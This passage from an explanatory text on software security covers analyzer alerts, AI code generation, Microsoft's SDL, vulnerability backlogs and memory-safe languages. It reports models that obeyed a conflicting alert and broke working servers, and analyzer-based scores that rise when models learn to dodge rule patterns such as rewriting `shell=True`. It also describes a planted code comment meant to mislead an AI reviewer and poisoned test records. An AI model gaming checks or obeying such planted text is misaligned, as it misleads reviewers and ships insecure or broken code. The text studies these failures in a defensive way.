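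Its replacement, Tricorder, runs many analyzers during code review. Google counts an alert as an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing about it, even if the analyzer was right, and no more than 10 percent of a check's alerts may be effective false positives. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each alert, and if too many click "Not useful", the Tricorder team switches the analyzer off until its authors improve it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" was getting about 250 clicks a day. These counts leave out alerts that nobody clicked on, so they don't give a fix rate, but they suggest that developers found most of the alerts they responded to worthwhile.

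The article on Google's tools gives other reasons why developers ignore alerts. The analyzer may be slow or separate from their usual tools, it may be unclear how to act on the alert, the bug may never seem to occur in practice, or the fix may be risky or take too much work. Sometimes developers don't understand the message. For example, about once a week, someone complained that a check on text formatting had miscounted the values in their code. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of formatting code and the developers were using others. The complaints stopped once the message included this explanation.

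Most of these alerts concern ordinary bugs. Facebook has a separate analyzer, Zoncolan, for security, and accepts more false alarms from it because a missed vulnerability can do more damage. During code review, its alerts go to a security engineer, who comments on the change if necessary. Facebook reports that people act on more than 80 percent of Zoncolan's alerts, and that Zoncolan detects 43 percent of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers find. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that analyzers can be very useful for security when specialists tune the rules to one codebase and handle the alerts.

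Checking each change separately can miss vulnerabilities that build up over several commits. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) collects 15 vulnerabilities that developers introduced into Python projects this way, through commits that were not obviously dangerous on their own. Semgrep and Bandit caught 2 of the 15 when they checked one commit at a time and 4 when they checked all the code together, so a nightly scan of all the code would also have missed most of them.

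### Giving a model alerts while it writes

Lunghi and colleagues tested whether models make better use of alerts. They compared several ways of giving an analyzer's findings to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three. The models wrote Python for three benchmarks, which the team chose because alerts mean something different in each.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How often analyzers raise alerts | How the team checked security |
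|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 73 | Very often, by design | Language model as judge |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Rarely | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 | Often, about something the task requires | Real exploits |

In a method called Steering, Semgrep checks the code each time the model finishes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it. It then adds the alert to the end of the request, along with advice on how to avoid the problem and an instruction to follow this advice only if it doesn't conflict with the task. The model continues from the line before. If the same alert comes back, the model rewrites the program from the beginning, because an early choice, such as which library to import, may have made the problem hard to avoid. The system allows at most five interruptions.

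If a model writing a calculator produces the line `return eval(expression)`, steering deletes the line, gives the model a warning that `eval` can run a visitor's code, and lets it try again. The earlier code stays, so the model has little to rewrite.

A second new method, Comment, puts the analyzer's message into the code as a note beginning "I will avoid this issue". The team also tested FDSP and PromSec, two existing methods that repeatedly revise a finished program with help from an analyzer, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without an analyzer. The table gives DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy. Tokens measure how much text the model wrote relative to a single attempt.

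| Method | Works | Judged secure | Works and is secure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 24.1× |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 12 points, a statistically significant gain, although more programs failed to work. Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyzer but used about ten times as many tokens as Steering. This suggests that much of the benefit of repair loops comes from having the model look at its code again, and that the analyzer's main advantage is to reduce the number of tokens needed. Steering saves less time than tokens because Semgrep has to run after every line. It took almost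 ten times as long as a single attempt, compared with 18 times as long for Self-Refine.

It's also unclear how much of Steering's gain comes from the analyzer. GPT-5.2 had written the advice attached to each alert in advance, so DeepSeek also had access to another model's knowledge. Comment, which passed on only the analyzer's own message, produced no improvement. The experiment also didn't include a plain security reminder, which takes almost no effort to add and substantially improved several recent models in other tests.

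The timing of an alert seems to matter less for models than for Facebook's developers. When FDSP used Semgrep instead of its usual analyzer, it reached 61.6 percent by repairing finished programs, close to the 64.4 percent that Steering reached by interrupting generation. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But a model has no other task to put aside when it receives an alert, and it receives the relevant code with the alert.

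Neither Qwen model improved significantly on any benchmark with any method. They removed the flagged code but often couldn't build a working program without it. Replacing Python's standard XML reader with a safer one is a local change, and DeepSeek with Steering solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2. Qwen2.5-72B solved 9 and broke 6. Replacing `eval` is harder, because the model has to write its own code to interpret the visitor's text. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Qwen2.5-72B is five times the size of the other Qwen model and had the same difficulty, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the difference from DeepSeek.

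### Vulnerable code without an alert

An analyzer's feedback can help a model fix only the flaws the analyzer flags. On SecEvalPlus, 62 to 87 percent of the models' working programs failed a security test, depending on the model, but Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6 percent of these insecure programs.

On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged 80 to 94 percent of the insecure working programs, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. For DeepSeek's programs, an alert was almost no help in predicting whether a program was vulnerable. On RiskyPy, 46 percent of its working programs were insecure, compared with 48 percent of those with an alert. On BaxBench, attackers could exploit 41 percent of its working applications and 39 percent of those with an alert.

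### Obeying alerts that contradict the task

Every BaxBench application has to accept connections from other machines, so the task instructions require the server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`. One of Semgrep's rules flags this setting because it can expose a program that should be private. The models had been told to put the task first, but they removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where this alert appeared and the original program had worked.

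The server then typically accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A developer who tries it on a laptop won't notice anything wrong, but once the company deploys it, neither customers nor attackers can reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that an attack broke into fell from 32 to 22 percent, but the share that were both working and secure also fell, from 39 to 29 percent. FDSP with its usual analyzer, Bandit, did even more damage, leaving only 2.4 percent of DeepSeek's applications working, compared with 66 percent without it.

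Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake of ignoring alerts too readily, which leaves vulnerabilities in place but doesn't break anything. The models followed a bad alert and broke working programs. Analyzers for both therefore need few false alarms, because people may stop paying attention to the alerts and models may act on the false ones. Google's limit of 10 percent would suit both, but on RiskyPy 39 to 52 percent of the working programs with an alert were secure.

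The models didn't follow every alert. Another rule warns about programs that fetch a web address chosen while the program is running, which many of the RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53 percent of these cases, so it can evidently prioritize the task over an alert, though not consistently. The 79 cases all involve one rule, and the models were writing single files that they couldn't run. A coding agent that could start the server and test it from another machine might notice the mistake.

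Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them, because telling the model to ignore them didn't work. They also suggest letting a model contest an alert by explaining why the task needs the flagged code. This would give models something like Google's "Not useful" button, but someone would have to check that the models' explanations were honest and correct.

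A coding agent could also correct the analyzer. Sajadi and colleagues gave two agents, Codex and Claude Code, 50 false alarms each and asked them to rewrite the CodeQL rule behind each one so that it would no longer flag the same harmless pattern in the same project. With a template for the type of false alarm, the agents succeeded in 56 and 62 percent of the tasks, and without one both succeeded in 28 percent. A looser rule can hide a real flaw, however. The researchers' own revised rules removed 82 percent of the false alarms they studied, but also silenced one of the eight alerts that pointed to a known vulnerability.

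### Scoring code with the analyzer that guided it

If the same analyzer guides a model and then scores its code, the score rises whether or not the code is more secure, because the model has learned from the alerts which patterns to avoid. For example, a rule might flag `shell=True`, which makes Python pass a command to the operating system's shell. The model could instead write `["sh", "-c", command]`, which passes the same dangerous text to the shell but doesn't match the rule.

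Lunghi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes on RiskyPy. They tested Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP with all three models, and scored the programs in two ways. When a program had to work and have no alerts, all 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement, of between 12 and 48 points. When it had to work and satisfy the independent judge, only 2 of the 12 improvements were significant, both with DeepSeek.

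With Steering, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that worked and had no analyzer alerts rose from 19 to 44 percent. The share that worked and were secure according to the judge fell from 35 to 31 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The judge is a language model and makes mistakes, and a test of 73 tasks could miss a modest real gain. But these limits can't plausibly explain why a 25-point improvement in the analyzer-based score didn't appear in the judge-based one.

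Many studies depend on analyzers for their results. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on model-written code that leading software engineering journals and conferences published in 2025. Eight of the nine used static analyzers to evaluate the code, and in four of those eight, nobody inspected the code by hand. Not all of these studies gave the model alerts first, so they aren't all circular, but they miss the flaws that the analyzers miss. The same problem arises in training when one analyzer supplies both the reward and the final score.

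An analyzer can accurately estimate the share of programs that are secure while misclassifying many individual programs. Semgrep passed 60 percent of Firouzi and Ghafari's GPT-4o programs as secure, and human reviewers passed 61 percent. But Semgrep missed almost half of the vulnerable programs, and its total was close only because it wrongly flagged about as many secure ones. This could be good enough for estimating an average on similar code, but it doesn't help a developer decide which program to fix.

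### Security lost over repeated revisions

A model's revisions often stop improving a program when they continue for long enough, contrary to the assumption behind repair loops. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed programs through ten rounds of revision and found that vulnerabilities accumulated, faster in later rounds than in earlier ones. This happened even when the prompts asked the model to improve security. The model often fixed an obvious flaw while introducing a less obvious one.

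The programs also became more complex, and more complex programs had more vulnerabilities. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra code rather than from the model becoming more error-prone with each round, but the programs are less secure either way.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found that code from three newer models also became less secure over repeated revisions, in both Java and Python. Requests for more features did the most harm. Analyzers detected only part of the decline, with degradation rates between 4.2 and 10.5 percent. A language model reviewing the same kind of changes found that reliability degraded at rates of 42.5 percent for GPT-5-Nano and 46.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The reviewing model looked for a wider range of problems and may have been too strict, but the gap is another reason not to use a clean analyzer report as the signal to stop revising.

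These results are consistent with the gain from Self-Refine. In that test, the model revised a short program with a fixed purpose for at most five rounds, and stopped sooner if it found nothing more to fix. A coding agent on a real project may revise the same files dozens of times, often to add something new. A few rounds of checking can improve a first draft, but the more changes the model makes, the more chances it has to remove a protection whose purpose is no longer obvious.

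Specific criticism may also help more than general advice. GPT-4o had criticised and revised its own code in the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled. When the model identified a particular function or flaw and described what to change, 64 percent of the programs were secure, compared with 56 percent when it gave general advice such as "sanitize inputs". This doesn't prove that specific criticism causes better repairs, because the model may be more specific about flaws that it can already fix.

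Running the program after each repair gives a repair loop better information than another analyzer report. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested repair loops on model-written web applications, using functional tests to catch broken features and exploits to check whether the vulnerability was gone. The results were positive but uneven, and the reliability of a repair depended strongly on its scope. The Qwen models also had difficulty when a fix required restructuring a program. A project can at least discard bad repairs by keeping the last version that passed both kinds of test, but someone has to write the exploits first.

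## Development processes: threat models, reviews and release checks

`delete_item` lets any visitor delete other people's items, a flaw that no analyzer alert would have revealed. A colleague would probably have prevented it by asking beforehand who should be allowed to delete an item. Development processes are meant to ensure that somebody asks such questions every time, even when a deadline is close.

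The best-known example is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). After Bill Gates sent a company-wide memo on "Trustworthy Computing" in January 2002, Microsoft pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training, according to a timeline in eWeek. The company then turned the effort into a permanent process, the SDL.

### The SDL from training to release

Lipner and Howard (2005) describe the process they helped to build at Microsoft in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. It was becoming compulsory for software that handled personal data, served organisations or connected to a network, but not for software such as stand-alone games for young children. Naraine (2005) reports in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* that Howard said the process covered about 90 percent of the company's products.

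Everyone who worked on this software had to take security training every year, because attacks change. The other steps followed the phases of a project.

| Phase | Main security steps |
|---|---|
| Requirements | A central security team assigns an adviser, and the product team sets security goals |
| Design | The team writes threat models and limits which features are exposed to attackers |
| Implementation | Programmers follow coding standards, run static analyzers, review code and feed the program malformed input (fuzzing) |
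| Verification | The team reviews and tests the finished version, including old code |
| Release | The central team carries out a final security review |
| Support | The team fixes reported vulnerabilities and investigates their causes |

People from outside the product team carried out the final review two to six months before the software was finished. They started with a questionnaire and an interview, then re-examined bugs that the product team had decided were harmless and checked whether newly reported vulnerabilities in similar software also affected this product. For a major release, they also tried to break into the software.

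If the review found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to fix them and also return to the phase that should have prevented them. Microsoft treated vulnerabilities reported after release the same way. A single report could lead the company to add a check to its analyzers, review a whole component or change its training, which could prevent many similar flaws.

Lipner and Howard wrote that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". Testers who attack a finished product have time to find only some of its flaws. If they find many, the earlier steps have failed, and fixing only those flaws leaves the rest in place.

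### Asking what could go wrong

Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most important part of the SDL. A threat model lists, before anyone writes the code, what an attacker could want and where they could get in. STRIDE, a common method that began at Microsoft, is named after six kinds of threat. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets out the steps. The team draws a diagram of the system's parts, the data that flows between them, and the boundaries where data arrives from someone less trusted. It then asks which of the six threats apply to each part. For the website with `find_item` and `delete_item`, the result might look like this.

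| Threat | Question | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can Bob log in as Alice? | Secure password storage |
| Tampering | Can Bob delete Alice's items? | An ownership check in `delete_item` |
| Repudiation | Can Bob delete something and deny it? | A log of deletions |
| Information disclosure | Can Bob see Alice's items? | Placeholders in `find_item` |
| Denial of service | Can Bob stall the site with searches? | A limit on requests |
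| Elevation of privilege | Can Bob gain an administrator's powers? | Permission checks on administrative pages |

Finally, the team estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, chooses defences, and records the risks it has decided to accept. Reviewers also use the list of threats to decide which code to read most carefully, and testers use it to choose which attacks to try.

The high ranking was the security team's opinion, which Lipner and Howard describe as anecdotal. They argue that bug counts understate the value of threat modelling because the counts omit flaws that it prevented. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to check.

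STRIDE has known weaknesses. According to *TRACE* (2026), a complicated diagram produces an unmanageable number of threats, the results depend on how good the diagram is, and the six categories don't cover whether someone was authorised to act. A hurried team could consider "tampering", think only of criminals altering data on its way to the server, and miss the ownership check. The method can also miss threats that arise only when several parts interact. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) points out that doing it well takes a lot of manual work and expertise.

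### Vulnerability counts before and after the SDL

Microsoft's products had far fewer reported flaws after the company introduced these measures. The 320-day, SQL Server and Exchange figures below come from a Microsoft progress post, the full-year comparison of Windows servers from Naraine, and the Vista figures from Computerworld. A security bulletin is a public notice that may cover more than one vulnerability.

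| Comparison | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, serious bulletins in first 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| The same two products, bulletins in first year | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins in 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, bulletins in 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Windows XP and Vista, vulnerabilities in first year | 129 | 66 | 49% |

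The two comparisons of Windows servers are hard to reconcile. If both used the same method, the count for Windows Server 2003 rose from 9 to 24 in the last six weeks of its first year, so the larger numbers may measure something slightly different. Microsoft (2005) put the first-year fall at 63 percent, but described it as a fall in vulnerabilities.

Windows Server 2003 and the two service packs went through only parts of the SDL. Vista was the first version of Windows to go through all of it. In Microsoft's *How I will judge Windows Vista Security*, Howard predicted that Vista would have up to 50 percent fewer critical vulnerabilities than XP over two years, and 30 percent fewer important ones. The first-year total fell by about half, which is encouraging, but that figure isn't broken down by severity.

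None of these comparisons can show how much of the fall the SDL caused. A product's count depends on how hard people look for flaws, and an analyst told Computerworld that companies were slow to switch to Vista, which gave attackers less reason to study it. The products also changed in other ways. For example, Windows Server 2003 had a more restrictive default configuration after its final security review, which protects customers but doesn't mean that programmers wrote safer code.

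The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons avoid some of this because each follows one product. But by the time the service packs came out, outsiders had already found many of the easier flaws and Microsoft had presumably fixed them, so some decline was likely anyway. The numbers are also small.

A change in Microsoft's severity ratings could also have distorted the server comparison. The company introduced the "important" rating only after Windows 2000. *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (Microsoft, 2004) explains that the company re-rated the older bulletins under the new rules. This was the right correction, though Microsoft had an interest in the result.

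In the same period, Microsoft introduced training, threat models, code reviews, automated analysis, penetration testing, and changes to its compiler and to how programs manage memory. Even if this security work caused the whole improvement, nobody can tell how much each part contributed. The falls are large enough that the effort as a whole probably helped, but a smaller company can't use them to decide which part to copy first. Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to make conclusive claims.

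Counts of flaws can also miss the benefit of measures that limit the damage from a flaw, because such measures don't reduce the number of flaws. Vista encouraged people not to run as administrators, and according to 12 of the 23 bulletins for Vista up to January 2008, the flaw did less harm to people who weren't running as administrators.

### Comparing many projects

Comparing many projects with different practices could separate effects that can't be separated using one company's history. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* with 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of reusable JavaScript and Python code. Scorecard, an automated tool, had rated each package from 0 to 10 on practices such as reviewing code before merging it.

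The practices explained at most 12 percent of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities. Packages with better overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability more for each extra point.

This result does not show that good practices cause flaws. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and popular projects probably attract both careful maintainers and people looking for bugs. One of the practices, publishing a security policy, can make flaws easier to report. The study also included only packages with at least one known vulnerability, so it left out any package that good practices had kept free of known vulnerabilities.

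Zahan and colleagues recommend four practices: active maintenance, code review, protection of the main version from unreviewed changes, and a security policy. These practices rank among the most useful in their models for predicting vulnerability counts. But a practice can help predict the count whether it is associated with more reported vulnerabilities or fewer, so the results don't support the claim that adopting the four will reduce vulnerabilities. Scorecard also can't detect whether a project has a threat model or whether a reviewer read a change before approving it.

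Popularity is less of a problem in the smaller Estonian study of completed checklists, because all its projects belonged to the same web application.

### Flaws that companies already know about

Finding flaws improves security only if someone fixes them. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) found that 82 percent of organisations had flaws that had been open for more than a year, up from 74 percent a year earlier. In 60 percent of organisations, some of these old flaws were both severe and highly exploitable. Organisations took 243 days to fix half of all flaws, and 358 days to fix half of those in third-party code.

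These figures come from 1.6 million applications and 141.3 million raw findings, according to the Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). Some of the findings will be false alarms, which a team might reasonably leave open indefinitely. Veracode also says that companies are testing more, so some of the flaws in the growing backlog would previously have gone unnoticed.

Other surveys suggest that the backlog does harm. Datadog (2026) found at least one known, exploitable vulnerability in the running services of 87 percent of organisations. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), nearly half of those who had suffered an incident in production said it involved a vulnerability that their security team had identified before release. Datadog sells security products, and the Cloud Security Alliance figure is self-reported, but the latter suggests that many organisations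 release software after their checks have found a vulnerability in it.

The median organisation in Veracode's data fixes about 10 percent of its flaws each month. If a company adds F new flaws a month and fixes a tenth of those open, the backlog B stops growing when

0.1 × B = F, or B = 10F

With 100 new flaws a month, the backlog settles at 1,000. If coding agents double the amount of new code without making it safer, new flaws rise to 200 a month and the backlog settles at 2,000, provided the company can also double its repairs. If its staff can fix only 100 flaws a month, the backlog grows by 100 every month.

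Old flaws can also spread, because agents study the surrounding code to match it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that each vulnerable pattern an agent follows can become a template for new ones. Fixing an old flaw may therefore do more good in a project that uses agents than in one that doesn't.

### The same steps for coding agents

Most steps of the SDL have an obvious counterpart for an agent.

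| Step for programmers | Counterpart for coding agents |
|---|---|
| Annual training | Fine-tuning, or updated rule files |
| Threat modelling | Listing risks before writing code |
| Security testing | Tests that the agent's code must pass |
| Code review | Review by a second model or a person |
| Final security review | Human approval before release |
| Learning from reported flaws | New rules, tests or training examples |

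Zhao and colleagues tested a simple form of planning on SusVibes, their benchmark of features from real projects. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the full list of weaknesses that the benchmark covers and had it choose the relevant ones before it wrote each feature. In another condition, they told it the correct weakness.

| Instructions | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
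| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% |
| Agent lists risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Agent receives the correct risk | 55.4% | 15.1% | 40.3% |

Across 186 tasks, listing the risks first produced about five more features that were both working and secure, but 13 fewer that worked at all. The increase of five could easily be due to chance. The drop in working but vulnerable features is clearer, and it happened partly because the agent secured some of them and partly because it broke others.

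The agent wasn't very good at predicting security weaknesses. It chose about seven per task, though usually only one was correct, and still missed the correct one in roughly a third to two fifths of cases. Even having the correct answer barely improved the result, so the harder part for this model was writing a defence that didn't break the feature. Newer models do much better on SusVibes and might make better use of a plan.

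Threat modelling also involves much more than choosing from a list of weaknesses. A list can include the category "missing authorization", but someone still has to decide what this particular website should allow, such as letting only an item's owner delete it. An agent can suggest such rules, but the website's owner has to confirm them.

A decision like this can become a test, which an agent can run any number of times. This one assumes that `add_item` stores an item and returns its number.

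```python
def test_bob_cannot_delete_alices_lamp(db):
    lamp = add_item(db, owner="alice", name="lamp")
    delete_item(db, Request(user="bob", args={"id": lamp}))
    assert find_item(db, "alice", "lamp")
```

The earlier version of `delete_item` fails the test, and the agent learns exactly what is wrong without an analyzer rule. The test should be based on the threat model rather than the finished code, because an agent that forgot about ownership when writing the function will probably forget it again when writing the tests. Direct evidence on how much such tests help is limited, since the repair loops that checked web applications with exploits began with finished code.

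The SDL's practice of learning from each flaw is harder to copy. *PRECEPT* (2026) proposes that an agent learn security principles from its own failed tests. It also counts code that rejects valid input as a failure, which is sensible because security advice has often made agents break working features. The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the tests or the record of failures. An attacker who could change either might teach the agent bad practices.

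### A second model as reviewer

Microsoft gave the final review to people outside the product team, and a company can similarly have one model review another's code. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that models trained on similar data share weaknesses. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors.

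Suppose a model puts a flaw in 20 of every 100 features, and a second model that reviews the code misses 30 percent of flaws in general. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 6 flawed features pass review, but if the reviewer misses 70 percent of the flaws the first model tends to write, 14 do.

Review can still help when the reviewing model shares its training with the model that wrote the code. The models in Blain and Noiseux's test recognised most of the flaws in their own code, so even a second look by the same model can help when it lacks a security norm, though less when it lacks the necessary knowledge.

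A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that blocked a pull request because of how it displayed secret data in the browser. The real vulnerability was a missing ownership check, as in `delete_item`. Many tests of AI reviewers would count this as a success because they score only whether the reviewer blocked the change. But a programmer who trusted the review would fix the wrong problem and resubmit the code with the vulnerability still in it.

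### AI tools that search whole codebases

In February 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code Security, which searches an entire codebase for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. OpenAI's Codex Security, from the same year, does the same job. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Claude Code Security tries to work out how the parts of a program interact instead of matching known patterns. It checks each finding in several stages, assigns it severity and confidence ratings, and leaves a person to approve any fix.

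Using the tool with Claude Opus 4.6, developers reportedly found more than 500 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including some that experts had missed for decades. This is strong evidence that models can find flaws that people and older tools miss. The count doesn't measure the tool's detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed, or its false-report rate, because the count excludes incorrect reports.

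False reports are a serious problem when vulnerabilities are rare. In a codebase with 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, a tool that catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would produce about 116 reports, of which 100 would be false. The extra checking stages are meant to remove these false reports, and whether the tool saves people time depends largely on how well they do so.

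Outside assessments are mixed. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, said in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that such tools did better than expected at finding and fixing complex vulnerabilities. He also called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". The two statements are compatible, since experts can use a good tool well while strangers send maintainers many unchecked reports.

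CSIS points out that a tool that reads only source code can't easily determine whether an attacker could reach a flaw in the running system, or whether the system is badly configured. An attacker may also have written text in the code to mislead the tool. If the tool is an AI reviewer, for instance, the attacker could write in a comment that a security team has already approved the function below it.

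Even a perfect search would only find flaws, and many companies already take most of a year to fix half of those they find. The suggested fixes may therefore be more valuable than the search, if people can check them quickly enough.

### More code than people can read

Companies sized their review teams for the amount of code people could write. Agents write much more, so either reviewers give each line less attention or changes wait longer for review. In the invented example below, a team can read 4,000 lines a week and catches half of the flaws in what it reads, and programmers introduce one flaw in every 1,000 lines.

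| Who writes the code | Lines | Flaws written | Flaws caught | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 4,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents, equally careful | 20,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Agents, half as many flaws per line | 20,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The same agents, reviewers read the riskiest fifth | 20,000 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The last row assumes that the riskiest fifth of the code contains 60 percent of the flaws. These agents make half as many mistakes per line as the programmers, but the company releases more than three times as many flaws, so users can be less secure even when a model writes safer code than people do.

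Reviewers can reduce their work by reading only some of the code, and a threat model is one way to choose which parts. The SDL already gave priority to code that attackers could reach, and Microsoft deliberately kept its central security team small, relying on training, tools and advisers to spread the work. For a website written by an agent, a person might read every change to logins, permissions and payments, and leave the page layout to automated checks. This saves less work than it seems to if code that nobody thought was risky can contain flaws.

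Surveys suggest that many people don't check agents' work thoroughly. *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, by the code-checking company Sonar, reports that 96 percent of developers didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that about a third of security chiefs still relied on manual review before launch.

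Requiring a person to approve each change does not guarantee that the person examines it. Maintainers who reviewed agents' security-related pull requests merged changes that added alerts about as readily as those that did not. Approval is more useful when the reviewer has something specific to check, such as a list of threats and the test that covers each one, and enough time to reject the change.

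### NIST's framework

The US standards body NIST has collected practices like these in its Secure Software Development Framework. A 2021 executive order led the US government to require organisations to declare that they follow secure development practices, so the framework also affects companies that would not have chosen it. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) divides the practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. It adds practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates.

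Much of the framework resembles the SDL, including its calls for training suited to each person's role, checks at key points in development, and a search for the root causes of vulnerabilities. Unlike the SDL, it describes the results an organisation should achieve and leaves the method open. Booth and colleagues say it isn't meant as a checklist. This flexibility makes it suitable for almost any company, but two companies can claim to follow it while doing very different amounts of work.

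NIST has also published a supplement for AI, SP 800-218A. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page describes the supplement's additions as specific to developing AI models. A company that has a coding agent write an online shop isn't developing a model, so it would mainly use the general framework, whose goals are the same whoever writes the code.

NIST's draft *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), open for public comment until November 2026, gives more specific guidance. It demonstrates the framework with real products and includes AI that automates the building and release of software. Sonar wants the framework itself to require developers to verify AI-written code. Such a rule would increase the amount of review needed but not the number of reviewers, so companies would probably comply largely through automated checks.

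## Languages and libraries that prevent whole classes of flaw

Training, reminders, alerts and reviews all depend on a programmer or model doing the right thing each time. A programming language or library can instead make a kind of flaw almost impossible to write by accident.

### How a memory-safe language checks an array

In C, an array is little more than the address of its first item. If a program reads `a[12]`, it gets whatever is stored twelve places past that address, even if the array has only ten items. An attacker who controls the index may be able to read a password stored nearby or, if the program writes to that location, corrupt the program's data.

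A compiler can remove a safety check that a programmer wrote. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes a C function that adds two non-negative numbers to get a position in an array, then checks that the sum isn't negative, because a sum too large for the computer's number format can wrap around to a negative one. The C standard lets a compiler assume that this never happens, so the widely used compiler gcc deletes the check as redundant. The program was therefore unsafe even though the programmer knew about the risk and had the habit of checking for it.

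Rust, a memory-safe language, stores an array's length along with its address. Reading an item works roughly like this:

```rust
fn get(items: &Items, i: usize) -> &Item {
    if i >= items.len { panic!("no such item") }
    unsafe { &*items.start.add(i) }
}
```

The type `usize` can't hold a negative number. If `i` is too large, the program stops with an error, which might take a service offline but doesn't expose memory. Otherwise the last line reads directly from an address, which Rust allows only inside a block marked `unsafe`. Code elsewhere can't change `start` or `len`, so an expert can confirm that the function is safe by reading one small module. Everyone else writes ordinary Rust, which can't read directly from an address and must go through functions like this one.

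Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It rejects code that might use memory after the program has freed it, an error called use-after-free.

### How a library can make cross-site scripting fail to compile

The same idea works for web pages. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google changed its JavaScript and TypeScript compilers to reject browser functions that can run an attacker's text as code. Programmers use replacements that accept only special types, such as `SafeHtml`. Suppose `name` is a visitor's search term:

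```typescript
const message = "<p>No results for " + name + "</p>";
document.write(message);                                  // rejected
safeDocumentWrite(document, message);                     // rejected
safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(message));  // accepted
```

The third line fails because `message` is ordinary text. A programmer can create a `SafeHtml` value in only four ways: from text typed into the source code, from a sanitizer that removes scripts, from a template that escapes whatever the program inserts, or from any text if a security expert approves. The compiler doesn't need to trace where `name` came from, which is the hard part of taint tracking.

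For databases, Google uses a type that programmers can build only from text fixed in the source code. With it, the first version of `find_item` wouldn't compile, while the version with placeholders would. `list_items`, the harmless function that analyzers flagged, wouldn't compile either. To resolve this false alarm, its author would have to make a small rewrite so that the function chooses between two fixed pieces of text, "name" and "price", instead of inserting the visitor's word after checking it.

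`delete_item` lacks an ownership check but still compiles, as it would in Rust. Once a team had decided that users may delete only their own items, it could define a type for "an item that this user owns" and make the delete function accept only that type.

### Google's results on the web

The hundreds of Google web applications that use these frameworks have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year, according to Kern. Google Photos, which has used them from the start, has never had one. The applications that use the safe database types have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. Google pays outside researchers to report such flaws, so the low numbers are unlikely to be due to a lack of interest in finding them.

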